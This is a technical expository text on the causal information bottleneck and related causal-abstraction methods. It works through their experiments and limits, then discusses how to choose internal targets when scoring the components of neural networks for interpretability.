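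The causal partition also provides no way to trade detail for a shorter summary. It is the coarsest partition that preserves every effect, and its definition doesn't rank the coarser partitions that lose only a little detail. The ordinary information bottleneck controls this trade-off with a weight, β. The causal information bottleneck adds a similar weight, and Simoes and colleagues prove that it can recover causal classes.

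### Continuous summaries and many variables

Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026), in *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, make the summaries part of the causal model. In the version they mainly study, each variable that has causes follows an equation of the form

X_j = Σᵢ f_ij(b_ij(X_i)) + η_j,

where the sum runs over the direct causes of X_j and η_j is independent noise. The bottleneck function b_ij compresses X_i into a few numbers, which may be continuous, and f_ij turns those numbers into an effect on X_j. For example, rainfall in West Africa may depend on the temperature of the Pacific only through whether there is an El Niño or a La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a climate cycle.

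Each arrow in the causal graph has its own bottleneck, so a variable can require different summaries for different effects. Bing and colleagues illustrate this with a point in the plane that has two effects. One depends only on the point's distance from the origin, and the other only on its quadrant. From observational data, their method learned a bottleneck for each effect, dividing the plane into concentric rings for the first and into quadrants for the second.

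Bing and colleagues state that two values of X that map to the same bottleneck value are causally equivalent for the target, as in causal feature learning. This is true of direct effects, but if X also affects the target through a third variable, two values with the same bottleneck value on the direct arrow can still differ in their total effect, because the other route may use different features of X. In a deep network, most pairs of distant units have many routes between them.

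The definition allows a bottleneck that copies its input without compressing it. Bing and colleagues rule this out in most cases by requiring each f to be injective, so that different bottleneck values have different effects. They prove that if two models have the same structural equations and additive noise, their bottlenecks differ only by an invertible relabelling. The bottlenecks therefore group states in the same way, though the values assigned to the groups are arbitrary.

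They describe this result as identifiability from observational data, but the proof starts from the structural equations. A researcher can learn these equations from observational data only by knowing the causal graph and adjusting for any confounders. Bing and colleagues say that the bottleneck cannot be learned from observational data alone when the cause and effect have an unmeasured confounder, and they suggest estimating it from a small randomised experiment.

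Their experiments use simulated data. The default setting has ten five-dimensional variables joined by two-dimensional bottlenecks, with 30,000 samples for linear models and 50,000 for nonlinear ones. They measure recovery by how well the true and learned bottlenecks predict each other. Recovery was good in all the linear settings and stopped improving at around 10,000 samples. It was worse in nonlinear models and declined as the number of variables grew, although more data largely made up for this.

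Another experiment varied the assumed size of a bottleneck whose true size was ten dimensions. Recovery improved until the assumed size reached ten and then levelled off, so overestimating the size does little harm, while underestimating it loses information. The size gives some control over the level of detail, but it is measured in dimensions rather than bits, and a single continuous dimension can hold any amount of detail.

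Exactness is a problem here as well. In a linear model, the bottleneck is smaller than the original variables only if the matrix of effects has low rank, and almost any small change to the matrix would give it full rank. Bottlenecks can make estimates more precise by adjusting for confounders with fewer variables, but Bing and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared under even small changes to the matrix.

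### Compressing first and looking for causes later

Höltgen (2021), in *Encoding Causal Macrovariables*, instead applies the ordinary information bottleneck first and tests for causation afterwards. The justification is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, which is that if two variables are statistically dependent, one causes the other or they share a common cause. So the variables that account for all the causal connections between two sets of measurements must also account for all the mutual information between them.

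Höltgen's causal autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. One compresses X into a few variables and uses them to predict both Y and the compressed form of Y. The other does the same with X and Y swapped. This step doesn't separate causes from correlates. In the example with bars, it would keep both kinds of bar because both help predict the behaviour.

A later step tests each pair of compressed variables for a causal direction. It predicts each variable from the other and checks whether the errors are independent of the predictor. If they are independent in only one direction, Höltgen infers that causation runs in that direction. This requires the effect to be a function of the cause plus independent noise. It also requires that two variables with a direct effect between them have no common cause, and Höltgen expects the test to fail when they do. Variables in a neural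 network that directly affect each other usually also have a common cause, because the input affects all the activations.

Höltgen tested the method on simulated images of 8 × 8 pixels, with one pair of variables that had a common cause and another pair in which one variable caused the other. The autoencoder found two variables on each side in all nine settings. The test then correctly found the direction for the causal pair and no direction for the pair with a common cause, but only after an extra step that rescaled the variables to make the errors as independent as possible.

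Höltgen also used Pacific wind and sea temperature data that Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) had analysed in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*. The 2016 method found El Niño and La Niña among its classes, but clustering the temperatures alone, or together with the winds, did not find El Niño. Höltgen's autoencoder found variables that matched two known types of El Niño. The total number of variables depended heavily on the settings, ranging from 2 to 16 on the temperature side, and the test found no evidence of a direct causal relationship. Interventions on the climate weren't possible in either study, so it's unclear whether the groups they found are causal classes.

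### Merging states that have different effects

A useful summary may have to merge states whose effects differ. Most definitions of causal abstraction forbid this, a rule that Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Total cholesterol, for example, violates the condition because it adds HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, to LDL, which raises it. Raising total cholesterol by a given amount therefore has no definite effect on the rate of heart disease.

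The formal condition is stricter than the definition of a causal class. Merged values must have the same effect for every setting of the noise terms, not just on average. Xia and Bareinboim's main example has three insurance plans. The approval rate for claims is 90% under plans 1 and 3 and 10% under plan 2, so plans 1 and 3 are in the same causal class. But each plan has its own noise term, and if these are independent, plans 1 and 3 would lead to different decisions on 18% of claims. In a neural network, the input acts as the noise. Merging activations by causal class therefore preserves the target's distribution over all inputs, but can change its value on individual inputs.

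Suppose an analyst groups the plans by price. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, so the cheap group contains both a good plan and a bad one. Xia and Bareinboim resolve this by treating setting the price to "cheap" as a random choice between the two cheap plans, so the effect depends on the probability of each plan. One company in the example sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and for its customers a cheap plan leads to approval 74% of the time. For another company, which sells them in the opposite ratio, a cheap plan leads to approval 26% of the time.

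Their method, projected abstraction, keeps the price as a variable and moves the choice between the cheap plans into the equation for approval. In the simpler model, the company therefore affects approval even when the price is fixed, although in the detailed model it acts only through the plan. This change makes the simpler model consistent, but its predictions about cheap plans hold only while each company keeps selling them in the same proportions.

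## The causal information bottleneck

When a summary has to merge states with different effects, some merges lose much more information about those effects than others. The causal information bottleneck (CIB) measures this loss in bits and weighs it against the length of the summary. It has the same form as the ordinary information bottleneck, but uses causal information gain as its relevance term. Simoes and colleagues presented the CIB at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

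### From two conditions to one objective

Simoes and colleagues call a summary T of X optimal for a target Y if it meets two conditions:

- Setting T gives a chosen amount of control over Y, so that I_c(Y | do(T)) = D.
- Among the summaries that give this much control, T keeps the fewest bits about X, so I(X;T) is as small as possible.

This is a minimisation with a constraint. The usual approach is to put a price β on the constraint and minimise I(X;T) − β(I_c(Y | do(T)) − D). The term βD is the same for every encoder, so one can drop it, which leaves

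I(X;T) − β I_c(Y | do(T)).

In practice the user chooses β, and D follows from that choice.

Causal information gain is H(Y) minus the causal entropy, and H(Y) doesn't depend on the encoder, so minimising the objective is the same as minimising I(X;T) + β H_c(Y | do(T)). The gain's dependence on the baseline H(Y), which is one of its problems, therefore can't change which encoder is best. Information flow would select the same encoders under the same intervention distribution, because it subtracts the same causal entropy from a different constant.

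Both measures still average over the other causes of Y, so when Y records whether X differs from an independent fair coin, the best summary is a constant.

The images with bars show what β does. A horizontal bar raises the probability of the behaviour from 0.25 to 0.75, and a vertical bar helps predict the behaviour without affecting it. Suppose all four kinds of image are equally common, both naturally and under intervention. A summary that records only the horizontal bar keeps 1 bit about the image and has a gain of 0.19 bits. A summary that records both bars keeps 2 bits and has the same gain, so the causal bottleneck never keeps the vertical bar. The ordinary bottleneck keeps both bars when β is high enough, because recording both raises the relevance from 0.19 to 0.28 bits.

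The causal bottleneck can also keep part of a distinction. For β up to 4, the best summary of these images is a constant, because the control gained by keeping more information doesn't justify the extra bits. At β = 5, the best summary is correct about the horizontal bar about 88% of the time, and it becomes more reliable as β grows.

### What it means to set a summary

The objective requires p(y | do(T = t)), but T is not a part of the system that anyone can set. It is a label for values of X, so setting T to t has to mean setting X to one of the values with that label. Simoes and colleagues choose among these values with what they call an intervention decoder:

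p*(x | t) = q(t | x) p*(x) / Σₓ′ q(t | x′) p*(x′).

This is Bayes' rule applied to the encoder. The prior p*(x) is the intervention distribution over values of X, which the paper takes to be uniform. The effect of setting T is then a weighted average of the effects of setting X:

p(y | do(T = t)) = Σₓ p*(x | t) p(y | do(X = x)).

For example, let X be a pair of bits and T their sum. Setting T to 2 means setting both bits to 1. Setting T to 1 means setting the pair to (0, 1) half the time and to (1, 0) the other half. If the encoder is random, a value of X that only sometimes gets the label t receives less weight when T is set to t.

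The encoder and a prior are enough to define an intervention on T. This may seem odd, because the effect of raising a room's temperature on individual particles depends on the kind of radiator. Simoes and colleagues reply that temperature exists independently of their method, whereas T is a label they invented, so they can decide what setting it means as long as they apply the decision consistently. That seems right for the calculation, but it doesn't make the answer unique. If values that share a label have different effects, the effect of setting T depends on the prior.

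### Estimating the effects from observation

The method doesn't need the full causal graph. It needs p(y | do(X = x)) for each x, from experiments or from a formula that recovers it from observational data. Simoes and colleagues use the backdoor formula. It requires a set of observed variables Z that X does not affect and that blocks every path connecting X and Y through an arrow into X. Within a group of cases that share the same z, the remaining association between X and Y is then causal, so one can measure it in each group and average over the groups. With the intervention decoder, this becomes

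p(y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z p(z) Σₓ p(y | x, z) p*(x | t).

In the mouse example, Z is the strain. Suppose that half of the mice are laboratory mice and half are wild-derived, and that 80% of the laboratory mice and 40% of the wild-derived mice are heavy, whether or not they carry a certain mutation. If 10% of the laboratory mice and 70% of the wild-derived mice carry the mutation, then 45% of carriers are heavy but 70% of non-carriers are. The backdoor formula averages 80% and 40% with equal weights, which gives 60% for both carriers and non-carriers, so the mutation has no effect.

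The formula also requires every combination of x and z to occur in the data. The images with bars don't meet this requirement, because the vertical bar appears only when the coin is on. Even someone who could observe the coin would never see a vertical bar with the coin off, and would have to draw one to find out what it does. When no suitable Z exists, a more general set of rules called the do-calculus sometimes gives another formula.

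### Full control recovers the causal classes

Suppose that compression doesn't matter and T only has to give as much control over Y as possible. Simoes and colleagues prove that the causal partition, which groups together the values of X with the same effect on Y, is then optimal, provided that T has at least as many states as there are causal classes.

The proof uses the concavity of entropy. If one mixes several distributions, the entropy of the mixture is at least the average of their entropies, and it is strictly greater unless the distributions are identical. Setting T to t produces exactly such a mixture. Writing p*(t) for how often someone sets T to t, every encoder therefore satisfies

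H_c(Y | do(T)) = Σ_t p*(t) H(Y | do(T = t))
≥ Σ_t p*(t) Σₓ p*(x | t) H(Y | do(X = x))
= Σₓ p*(x) H(Y | do(X = x)).

The last line doesn't depend on the encoder, so no encoder can have a lower causal entropy. An encoder reaches this minimum only if no state of T mixes values of X with different effects. The causal partition meets this condition. (The published proof prints the inequality the wrong way round at one step, but its conclusion is correct.)

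If T has exactly as many states as there are causal classes, each class must have exactly one state, because no two classes can share one. The causal partition is therefore the only optimum, apart from relabelling. If T has more states, it can split a class among several of them, even at random, without losing any control. Any weight on compression favours the causal partition over such splits, because the splits keep extra bits about X without adding control.

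The same inequality measures how much information about Y is lost by merging classes, which the definition of a causal class does not. If someone sets two values of X equally often, and they give Y = 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, merging them raises the entropy of Y by an average of 0.53 bits when X takes one of those values. If the probabilities are 0.500 and 0.501, the increase is less than a millionth of a bit. The two values are in different causal classes in both cases, but the CIB would merge them in the second case at any ordinary β.

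### Searching for the best encoder

Tishby and colleagues' algorithm for the ordinary bottleneck alternates between two steps. The first uses the current encoder to calculate the probability of each state of T and the distribution of Y given that state. The second puts these values into the formula for an optimal encoder to get a new one. According to Simoes and colleagues, this algorithm doesn't carry over to the CIB because its derivation relies on writing mutual information as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not possible for causal information gain. The condition for an optimum also becomes much more complicated. They use gradient descent instead, though they don't claim that a similar algorithm is impossible.

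The encoder is a table with a row of probabilities for each value of X, and the algorithm optimizes it by projected gradient descent. Each step moves the table in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, then replaces any row that is no longer a valid probability distribution with the nearest one that is. For example, a step might change the row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.2, −0.2), which is then replaced with (0.85, 0.15, 0).

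Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the objective worse but a better encoder exists elsewhere. This is a risk here because I(X;T) is a convex function of the encoder while the causal entropy is a concave one, and their sum can have many local minima. For the two harder experiments, Simoes and colleagues add simulated annealing. At each step, the algorithm proposes a jump to a random nearby encoder. It accepts the jump if the objective falls, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−increase/temperature). If it rejects the jump, it takes an ordinary gradient step. The temperature starts at 10 and falls by 1% per step, so jumps that raise the objective become rarer.

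Many of the local minima were encoders that left some states of T unused. Penalising these encoders made the search much more reliable at full control. The researchers also ran several optimisers for each problem, from 4 in the simplest experiment to 12 in the hardest.

The original algorithm may be easier to adapt than the paper suggests. Causal information gain is not a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it differs by a constant from information flow, which is one. Working through the same derivation with information flow gives the update

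q(t | x) = q(t) · exp(−β · [p*(x)/p(x)] · D[p(y | do(x)) ‖ p(y | do(t))]) / Z(x, β),

where p(x) is the natural frequency of x and D uses natural logarithms. This is the ordinary formula with effects in place of predictions, plus the ratio p*(x)/p(x). The ratio appears because the compression term uses natural frequencies and the relevance term uses the intervention distribution. Alternating updates of this kind never increase the objective, although they can also stop at a local minimum.

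### Three experiments

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems for which they knew the best summary at full control. They rescaled the objective to (1 − γ) I(X;T) − γ I_c(Y | do(T)), which has the same minima as the original when γ = β/(1 + β). They then varied γ in steps of 0.2 from 0, where only compression counts, to 1, where only control counts.

In the first experiment, Y depends on whether X is odd or even, with some noise, and nothing confounds X and Y. The summary T has two states, and the best summary is the parity of X.

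In the second, X is a pair of bits, X₁ and X₂, which affect Y only through their sum. A variable W, equal to 0 or 3, affects both X₁ and Y. T has three states, and the sum is the best summary.

The third is a version of the mouse example, with four possible mutations and a confounding strain. The mutations affect body mass through the quantity

X₁ + X₂ + (2 − X₃) · X₁ · X₂.

A mutation at position 1 or position 2 alone contributes 1. Mutations at both contribute 4, or 3 if position 3 is also mutated. A mutation at position 3 has no other effect, and one at position 4 has none. The 16 combinations therefore fall into four causal classes, and T has four states.

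The researchers compared each learned summary with the best one using the variation of information, which measures the uncertainty left about each summary once the other is known. It is zero when the two are the same up to relabelling. At γ = 1, the CIB found the best summary in all three experiments. At γ = 0, the summaries kept no information about X, and control never fell as γ rose. The same held when the researchers changed the noise in each system.

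Different values of γ often gave the same amount of control. This isn't surprising, because a summary has to provide enough control to justify using any bits. In the example with bars, every γ up to 0.8 would give a constant summary, since γ = 0.8 corresponds to β = 4.

The researchers then ran the ordinary bottleneck on the same systems. It found the parity of X, as expected, since that experiment has no confounder, but it didn't find the best summary in either of the other two, even at γ = 1.

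### How the ordinary bottleneck fails

The two encoders for the addition experiment were as follows.

| X₁ | X₂ | State in the causal bottleneck (the sum) | State in the ordinary bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary encoder differs from the sum in two ways. It separates (0, 1) from (1, 0), although they have the same effect, and it merges (0, 0) with (0, 1), although they have different effects. Simoes and colleagues emphasise the first difference, but only the second reduces control. An encoder that separated all four pairs would also separate (0, 1) from (1, 0), but would still give as much control as the sum.

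This result is consistent with the causal coarsening theorem of Chalupka and colleagues. Even in its weaker form, the theorem implies that two values with different effects almost never give exactly the same prediction, so a summary that keeps every difference in prediction should also keep every difference in effect. Such a summary would need four states here, but T has only three. The ordinary bottleneck therefore has to merge two of the pairs, and it uses the merge that reduces prediction least, which need not be the one that reduces control least.

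A simplified version of the system shows how this can happen. Let W be 0 or 3 with equal probability. X₁ is 1 when W is 3 and 0 when W is 0, except 10% of the time, when these values are swapped. X₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Y is W + X₁ + X₂ half the time and W otherwise.

| Summary | Mutual information with Y | Causal information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.74 bits | 0.47 bits |
| The ordinary encoder above | 0.85 bits | 0.32 bits |

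Among all encoders with three states, the ordinary encoder in the table predicts Y best. Its output always determines X₁, which is a good predictor of W, and W changes Y by 3. The sum doesn't determine X₁ when it equals 1. But setting X₁ has no effect on W, so the correlation between them is useless to someone who wants to change Y.

This may not explain the published result. Under the paper's printed equations, the sum carries about 0.61 bits about Y and the reported encoder about 0.53, so an ordinary bottleneck that found its optimum would have returned the sum. The reported encoder becomes the best one if X₁ does not depend on X₂, so the printed equation for X₁ may contain an error. If the equation is correct, the search may have stopped at a local minimum.

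The example with bars has the same problem when T has three states. The ordinary bottleneck merges the images with only a vertical bar and only a horizontal bar, because their predictions, 0.4 and 0.6, are the closest. Their effects are 0.25 and 0.75, so the merge reduces the gain from 0.19 to 0.09 bits.

In the mutation experiment, the ordinary bottleneck put all mice with mutations at positions 1 and 2 into one state, whether or not they had the protective mutation at position 3. It used the spare state for mice with mutations at positions 3 and 4 only, which have the same causal effect as no mutations. The explanation does fit the printed equations here, but the gain in prediction is only about 0.003 bits. A breeder who relied on this summary would never learn about the protective mutation, so choosing a summary for such a small gain can hide an effect that matters in practice.

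### Limits

The tests use small encoders, the largest with 16 rows and 4 columns. The number of rows doubles with each additional binary variable, so an encoder for a layer of 20 binary units would need over a million rows. Simoes and colleagues expect that larger problems will need better ways of avoiding local minima.

The method also requires discrete variables, whereas activations in a neural network are usually continuous. The researchers suggest training a neural network as the encoder, as others have done for the ordinary bottleneck, but they did not try this. Bing and colleagues' method already handles continuous variables because it assumes a form for the structural equations and estimates the summary by regression, but the quality of its summaries depends on how well that assumption holds.

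In all three experiments, T had as many states as there were causal classes, a number that someone studying an unfamiliar system won't know. With too few states, the method has to merge classes, and with too many it can split them if compression has no weight (γ = 1). One check is to add states until control stops rising, though each additional state makes the search harder.

The need for known effects is a more basic limit. Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, argues that the method is circular when used alone, because computing the gain requires a causal graph and learning an accurate graph requires a good summary. This is a fair concern for observational data, but it applies less when someone can set X and record what happens to Y, since the effects then come directly from the experiment. Anyone with access to a neural network's activations can do this, although X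 may have far too many values to try them all.

Even an optimal summary describes only how Y responds to X. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) includes the CIB objective among measures for judging a simplified model of a system, and points out that such measures don't determine the mechanism. If a unit copies its input directly in one network and inverts it twice in another, setting the input has the same effects in both, so the CIB gives them the same summary.

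### Other bottlenecks called causal

Several other methods combine causal ideas with the information bottleneck, but many still measure relevance by association. They usually aim for predictions that stay accurate when conditions change, rather than for control.

Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, considers a target that is observed in one environment and must be predicted in another. The method restricts the encoder to the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable in the graph helps to predict the target. The method then applies an ordinary bottleneck to the blanket, assuming that the relation between the blanket and the target is the same in both environments.

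In Javidian's main illustration, a few variables cause the target, and many proxies depend on the same causes. The proxies rise with the target in the first environment and fall as it rises in the second. A bottleneck restricted to the blanket predicted the target well in the second environment, with an R² of 0.82. A bottleneck that could use all the variables had an R² of −15.89 there, far worse than always guessing the average.

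Javidian attributes this failure to the bottleneck compressing the proxies, which dominate the data. But the same paper proves that restricting the encoder to the blanket loses nothing in linear models with Gaussian noise, such as this one. The proof also implies that the best unrestricted encoder gives the proxies no weight, so both encoders should have performed equally well with unlimited data. The difference must therefore come from how the unrestricted encoder was estimated. This makes the result better evidence that the restriction helps estimation than that an ordinary bottleneck favors unstable proxies.

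A Markov blanket is also the wrong set of variables for control. If the target is the temperature of a room, the blanket includes the reading on a thermometer, which predicts the temperature well. Changing the reading doesn't warm the room, so its causal information gain is zero and the CIB would drop it. Javidian's method can instead use only the direct causes, which avoids this problem, but its relevance term is still ordinary mutual information.

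Javidian describes two related approaches from 2022. Hua and colleagues try to separate features that are robust to small, deliberate changes in the input from those that are not. Li and colleagues look for summaries whose relation to the target stays the same across several environments. This stability can be a sign of causation, but it isn't proof, because a confounder that acts the same way in every environment also produces a stable association.

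*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) compresses a graph into a summary, a part of the graph that it calls the causal subgraph. The objective rewards mutual information between this subgraph and the target. The paper acknowledges that this alone does not guarantee a purely causal subgraph, and that isolating causal effects requires additional interventions.

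## Using an internal variable as the target in place of the output

The target of the causal bottleneck can be an internal variable of a network instead of its output. Simoes and colleagues define causal information gain for any two variables in a causal model, and every activation in a network is such a variable. An internal target can be a single activation or a group of them. The importance of a component h to an internal target Z is I_c(Z | do(h ~ h′)), where h′ is the intervention distribution. To measure it, one runs the network on a sample of inputs, replaces h with values drawn from h′, and recomputes everything between h and Z. The run can stop at Z because the calculation doesn't use the output. Information flow can be measured for an internal target in the same way.

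### A toy network

A small example shows how the choice of target matters. A network's inputs a, b and c are independent fair bits. Its first hidden layer has four units: h₁ = a, h₂ = b, h₃ = c and h₄ = a. Its second has two: z₁ = h₁ AND h₂, and z₂ = h₃. The output is z₁, and no later unit uses h₄ or z₂. An experimenter sets one first-layer unit at a time, to 0 and to 1 equally often.

| Unit | Mutual information with (z₁, z₂) | Causal information gain for (z₁, z₂) | Causal information gain for the output |
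|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| h₂ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₄ | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

Without intervention, z₁ equals 1 a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. z₂ adds 1 bit, so the pair has 1.81 bits. Setting h₁ to 0 fixes z₁ at 0 and leaves only the bit from z₂. Setting h₁ to 1 makes z₁ a copy of b, so the pair has 2 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, so the gain is 0.31 bits. Information flow equals the gain here because randomising any one of these units leaves the target's entropy unchanged.

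The unit h₄ predicts the target just as well as h₁, since both copy a. But setting h₄ changes nothing, so its gain is zero for either target. Using interventions instead of associations therefore corrects the score of h₄. Replacing the output with an internal target changes only the score of h₃.

An earlier paper, *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), also allowed any variable as the target. It measures the effect of one variable on another as the probability of some value after an intervention minus its probability without one, averaged over the values of the cause. These differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. For example, setting h₁ to 1 raises the probability that z₁ = 1 from 1/4 to 1/2, and setting it to 0 lowers the probability to 0, so the average is zero. The effects of any cause without a confounder also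 average to zero if its values are weighted by their natural frequency. The paper's average also takes observations into account. If someone has observed that z₁ = 1, then h₁ must have been 1, and the average effect is 1/4. This is useful for explaining a single outcome, but less useful for ranking components over many inputs.

### Effects that stop before the output

An effect on the output has to pass through every stage of the computation in between. Suppose Z is the complete next state, meaning that it contains everything the rest of the network uses, so that the output is a function of Z. Then for any component h before Z,

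p(y | do(h)) = Σ_z p(y | z) p(z | do(h)).

If setting h doesn't change the distribution of Z, it can't change the distribution of the output. The same is true for each input separately. An experimenter who finds no effect on the complete next state can therefore ignore h without running the rest of the network.

The converse fails, as h₃ shows. It has a large effect on the next state and none on the output.

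The target also has to be complete. With z₂ alone as the target, h₁ and h₂ would both have a gain of zero, although they are the only units that affect the output. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, and a complete state has to include those activations. In a transformer, this means including the running sum that each layer adds to, at every position in the text.

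When screening components, checking whether a component has any effect on the next layer's state is safer than measuring the size of that effect, at least if the measure is causal information gain. Simoes and colleagues showed that the gain can be larger for a distant variable than for a near one, and a small change to their example reduces the gain for the near variable to zero. Let X be x₁ or x₂ with equal probability. If X is x₁, the next layer takes one of four states with equal probability, and if X is x₂, it takes a fifth state. The output records only whether the layer is in the fifth state. Without intervention, the layer has an entropy of 2 bits. If an experimenter always sets X to x₁, the layer's entropy is still 2 bits, so the gain for the layer is 0. But the output's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, so the gain for the output is 1 bit. Screening components by their gain for the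 next layer would therefore discard X, even though X completely determines the output.

A component like h₃, which affects an internal variable but not the output, is harder to interpret. Its internal effect could be part of the network's structure or just noise. In the toy network, we can tell which from the weights, because z₂ has no outgoing connections, but we can't tell from the gain. Suppose the network had a fourth input bit, d, and the output were z₁ OR (z₂ AND d), where OR gives 1 if either side is 1. If d were 0 throughout the test data, every number in the table would stay the same, even though h₃ could now affect the output through z₂ when d is 1.

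An effect can also disappear because later components cancel it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes two such patterns in networks. In self-repair, other components compensate for a change to one component. In erasure, a later component removes what an earlier one contributed. Only a target placed before the correction would reveal the effect. Dismissing a component as noise when self-repair hides its effect would be a mistake, since the output may depend on that component when nobody is intervening.

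However, a score with an internal target also counts interference, meaning useless connections that an output-based score can screen out. I_c can't distinguish these connections from a dormant route or a backup. A gain of 1 bit from h₃ to z₂ is therefore evidence of a mechanism, but finding out whether the mechanism has a function requires further tests, such as new inputs or interventions on several components at once.

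### What makes the target matter

The main objection to internal targets is that they lead to a regress. If h₃ matters because it affects z₂, we still have to explain why z₂ matters, and saying that z₂ affects some later unit only moves the question to that unit. The output at least matters for familiar reasons, since people use it and training depends on it.

One way to avoid singling out a target is to take all later states together. Unfortunately, in a deterministic network this is the same as taking the complete next state. Write Z for the next state and W for everything after it. By the chain rule for causal information gain,

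I_c(Z, W | do(h)) = I_c(Z | do(h)) + I_c(W | Z, do(h)),

and the last term is zero, because Z already determines W. In the toy network, adding the output to the target (z₁, z₂) leaves all four scores as they were. An effect that dies after one step counts as much as one that lasts to the end, so this reply stops the regress by giving credit to nearly everything. One could instead report the effect at each depth separately. The gain from h₃ would then be 1 bit at the next layer and 0 at the output, while h₁ would have 0.31 bits at both. That is more informative than a single total, though it still doesn't say which depth is the important one.

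A more selective reply is to use a variable that researchers have identified on other grounds, such as the state of a board game or an intermediate result in a calculation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the benefit with a small network that adds four numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the sum of the last two, and the output adds the two units. For the input 3, 4, 5, 2, both units equal 7 and contribute equally to the output of 14. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, therefore gives them the same score, although they have different roles. The paper presents this as a limit on what a single number for causal impact can express, not as a flaw in the method.

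Using an internal variable as the target shows how the network groups the four numbers it adds. Suppose each number is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 9. With the output as the target, each number has a gain of about 0.21 bits, and these gains would be the same if the network added the numbers in another order. With the first hidden unit as the target, the first two numbers each have a gain of 0.71 bits and the last two have none.

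However, the reasons for identifying a variable often refer back to the output. The belief states that Shai and colleagues found in transformers are interesting because an ideal observer needs them to predict later symbols, and a partial sum is interesting because the network is supposed to produce a total. In such cases the regress ends at the output, or at a wider version of it that includes later outputs. If the only reason is that a probe can decode the variable, the network may not use it at all.

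Ideally, the system itself would supply the target. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to define meaningful information this way. They object that if a researcher assigns a goal to a system, information that serves the goal has meaning "for the external scientist", not for the system. They instead use the system's own continued existence, which they measure by how low the entropy of its state remains over time. To test whether information matters, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and see whether the system becomes worse at maintaining its existence. A bird that has hidden food is more likely to die if it is moved to a forest chosen at random, so its memory of the hiding places counts as meaningful. Moving a rock to another field doesn't affect how long it lasts.

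A trained network seems more like the rock. Its weights don't change when it processes an input, and scrambling its activations makes its answers worse without making it less likely to survive. So this approach probably gives no target for most networks, even if it works well for organisms. The researcher also has to make some choices, including where the system ends and the environment begins, and over what period to measure survival.

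The remaining reply is to end the chain at the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) argues for this in image recognition. A network may represent edges and textures all over an image, including in places unrelated to the object it has to recognise. The paper therefore scores hidden units by their contributions to the output, to separate the features that drive the output from those that are irrelevant to it. Scoring units by their contributions to an internal variable could easily give credit to both kinds of feature.

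Using the output as the target still involves a choice, because the output consists of many numbers. The paper reduces them to one in several ways, such as taking the score of a single class, the sum of the highest scores, or the entropy of the scores. A unit that makes the network more confident without changing its top-scoring class could matter a great deal for the entropy but very little for a comparison of classes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's objection also applies here, since people decide that the output is what matters.

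The regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call a component important without saying what it is important to. It is much less serious for the claim that h₃ is important to z₂, which is complete as it stands and easy to check. The choice of target then depends on the purpose. The output is clearly the right target for making a network smaller without changing its answers, but learning how the network adds four numbers requires the partial sums.

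### Setting a whole layer

Applying the same measure to a whole layer of a deterministic network is almost uninformative. If no connection bypasses the layer, setting every unit in it fixes everything after it, so the causal entropy is zero and the gain is H(Z), the entropy of the target.

In the toy network, the gain from the whole first layer to (z₁, z₂) is 1.81 bits. Changing z₁ from h₁ AND h₂ to h₄ AND h₂ replaces h₁ with h₄ as an input to z₁, but the gain is still 1.81 bits. It would be the same for any other function that produced a target with the same entropy.

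Mutual information between a network's input and its layers has a similar problem. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh. If the input is continuous, the mutual information is infinite. If the input comes from a finite data set, almost any choice of weights gives different activations to different inputs, so each layer keeps all the information about the input. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits at every layer and stage of training. Even a layer with a single neuron almost always keeps all of it (*Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, 2019).

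Earlier studies had nonetheless reported that layers lose information during training. Those studies had sorted activations into bins before calculating the information, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the result depends on bin size. With small enough bins, the estimate stays at its full value throughout training. The studies had instead measured clustering, as activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together and fell into the same bins.

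Determinism also affects the bottleneck. Suppose the target Z is a function of the layer h, and that interventions set each state of the layer as often as it naturally occurs. A summary T of the layer can't carry more bits about Z than it keeps about h, and the two amounts are equal if T records only Z. The best possible score is therefore (1 − β) times the number of bits about Z. If β is below 1, the best summary is a constant, and if β is above 1, it records Z in full. At β = 1 the two tie, and no value of β favors a summary that records only part of Z. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) reaches a related conclusion about the ordinary bottleneck, that the layers of a deep network with no errors show no strict trade-off between compression and prediction.

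The grouping can still be useful. For the toy network, the best summary at high β sorts the 16 states of the first layer into four classes, ignoring h₄ and merging the three combinations of h₁ and h₂ that give z₁ = 0. This works because AND discards information. If every state of a layer has a different successor, each state is its own class.

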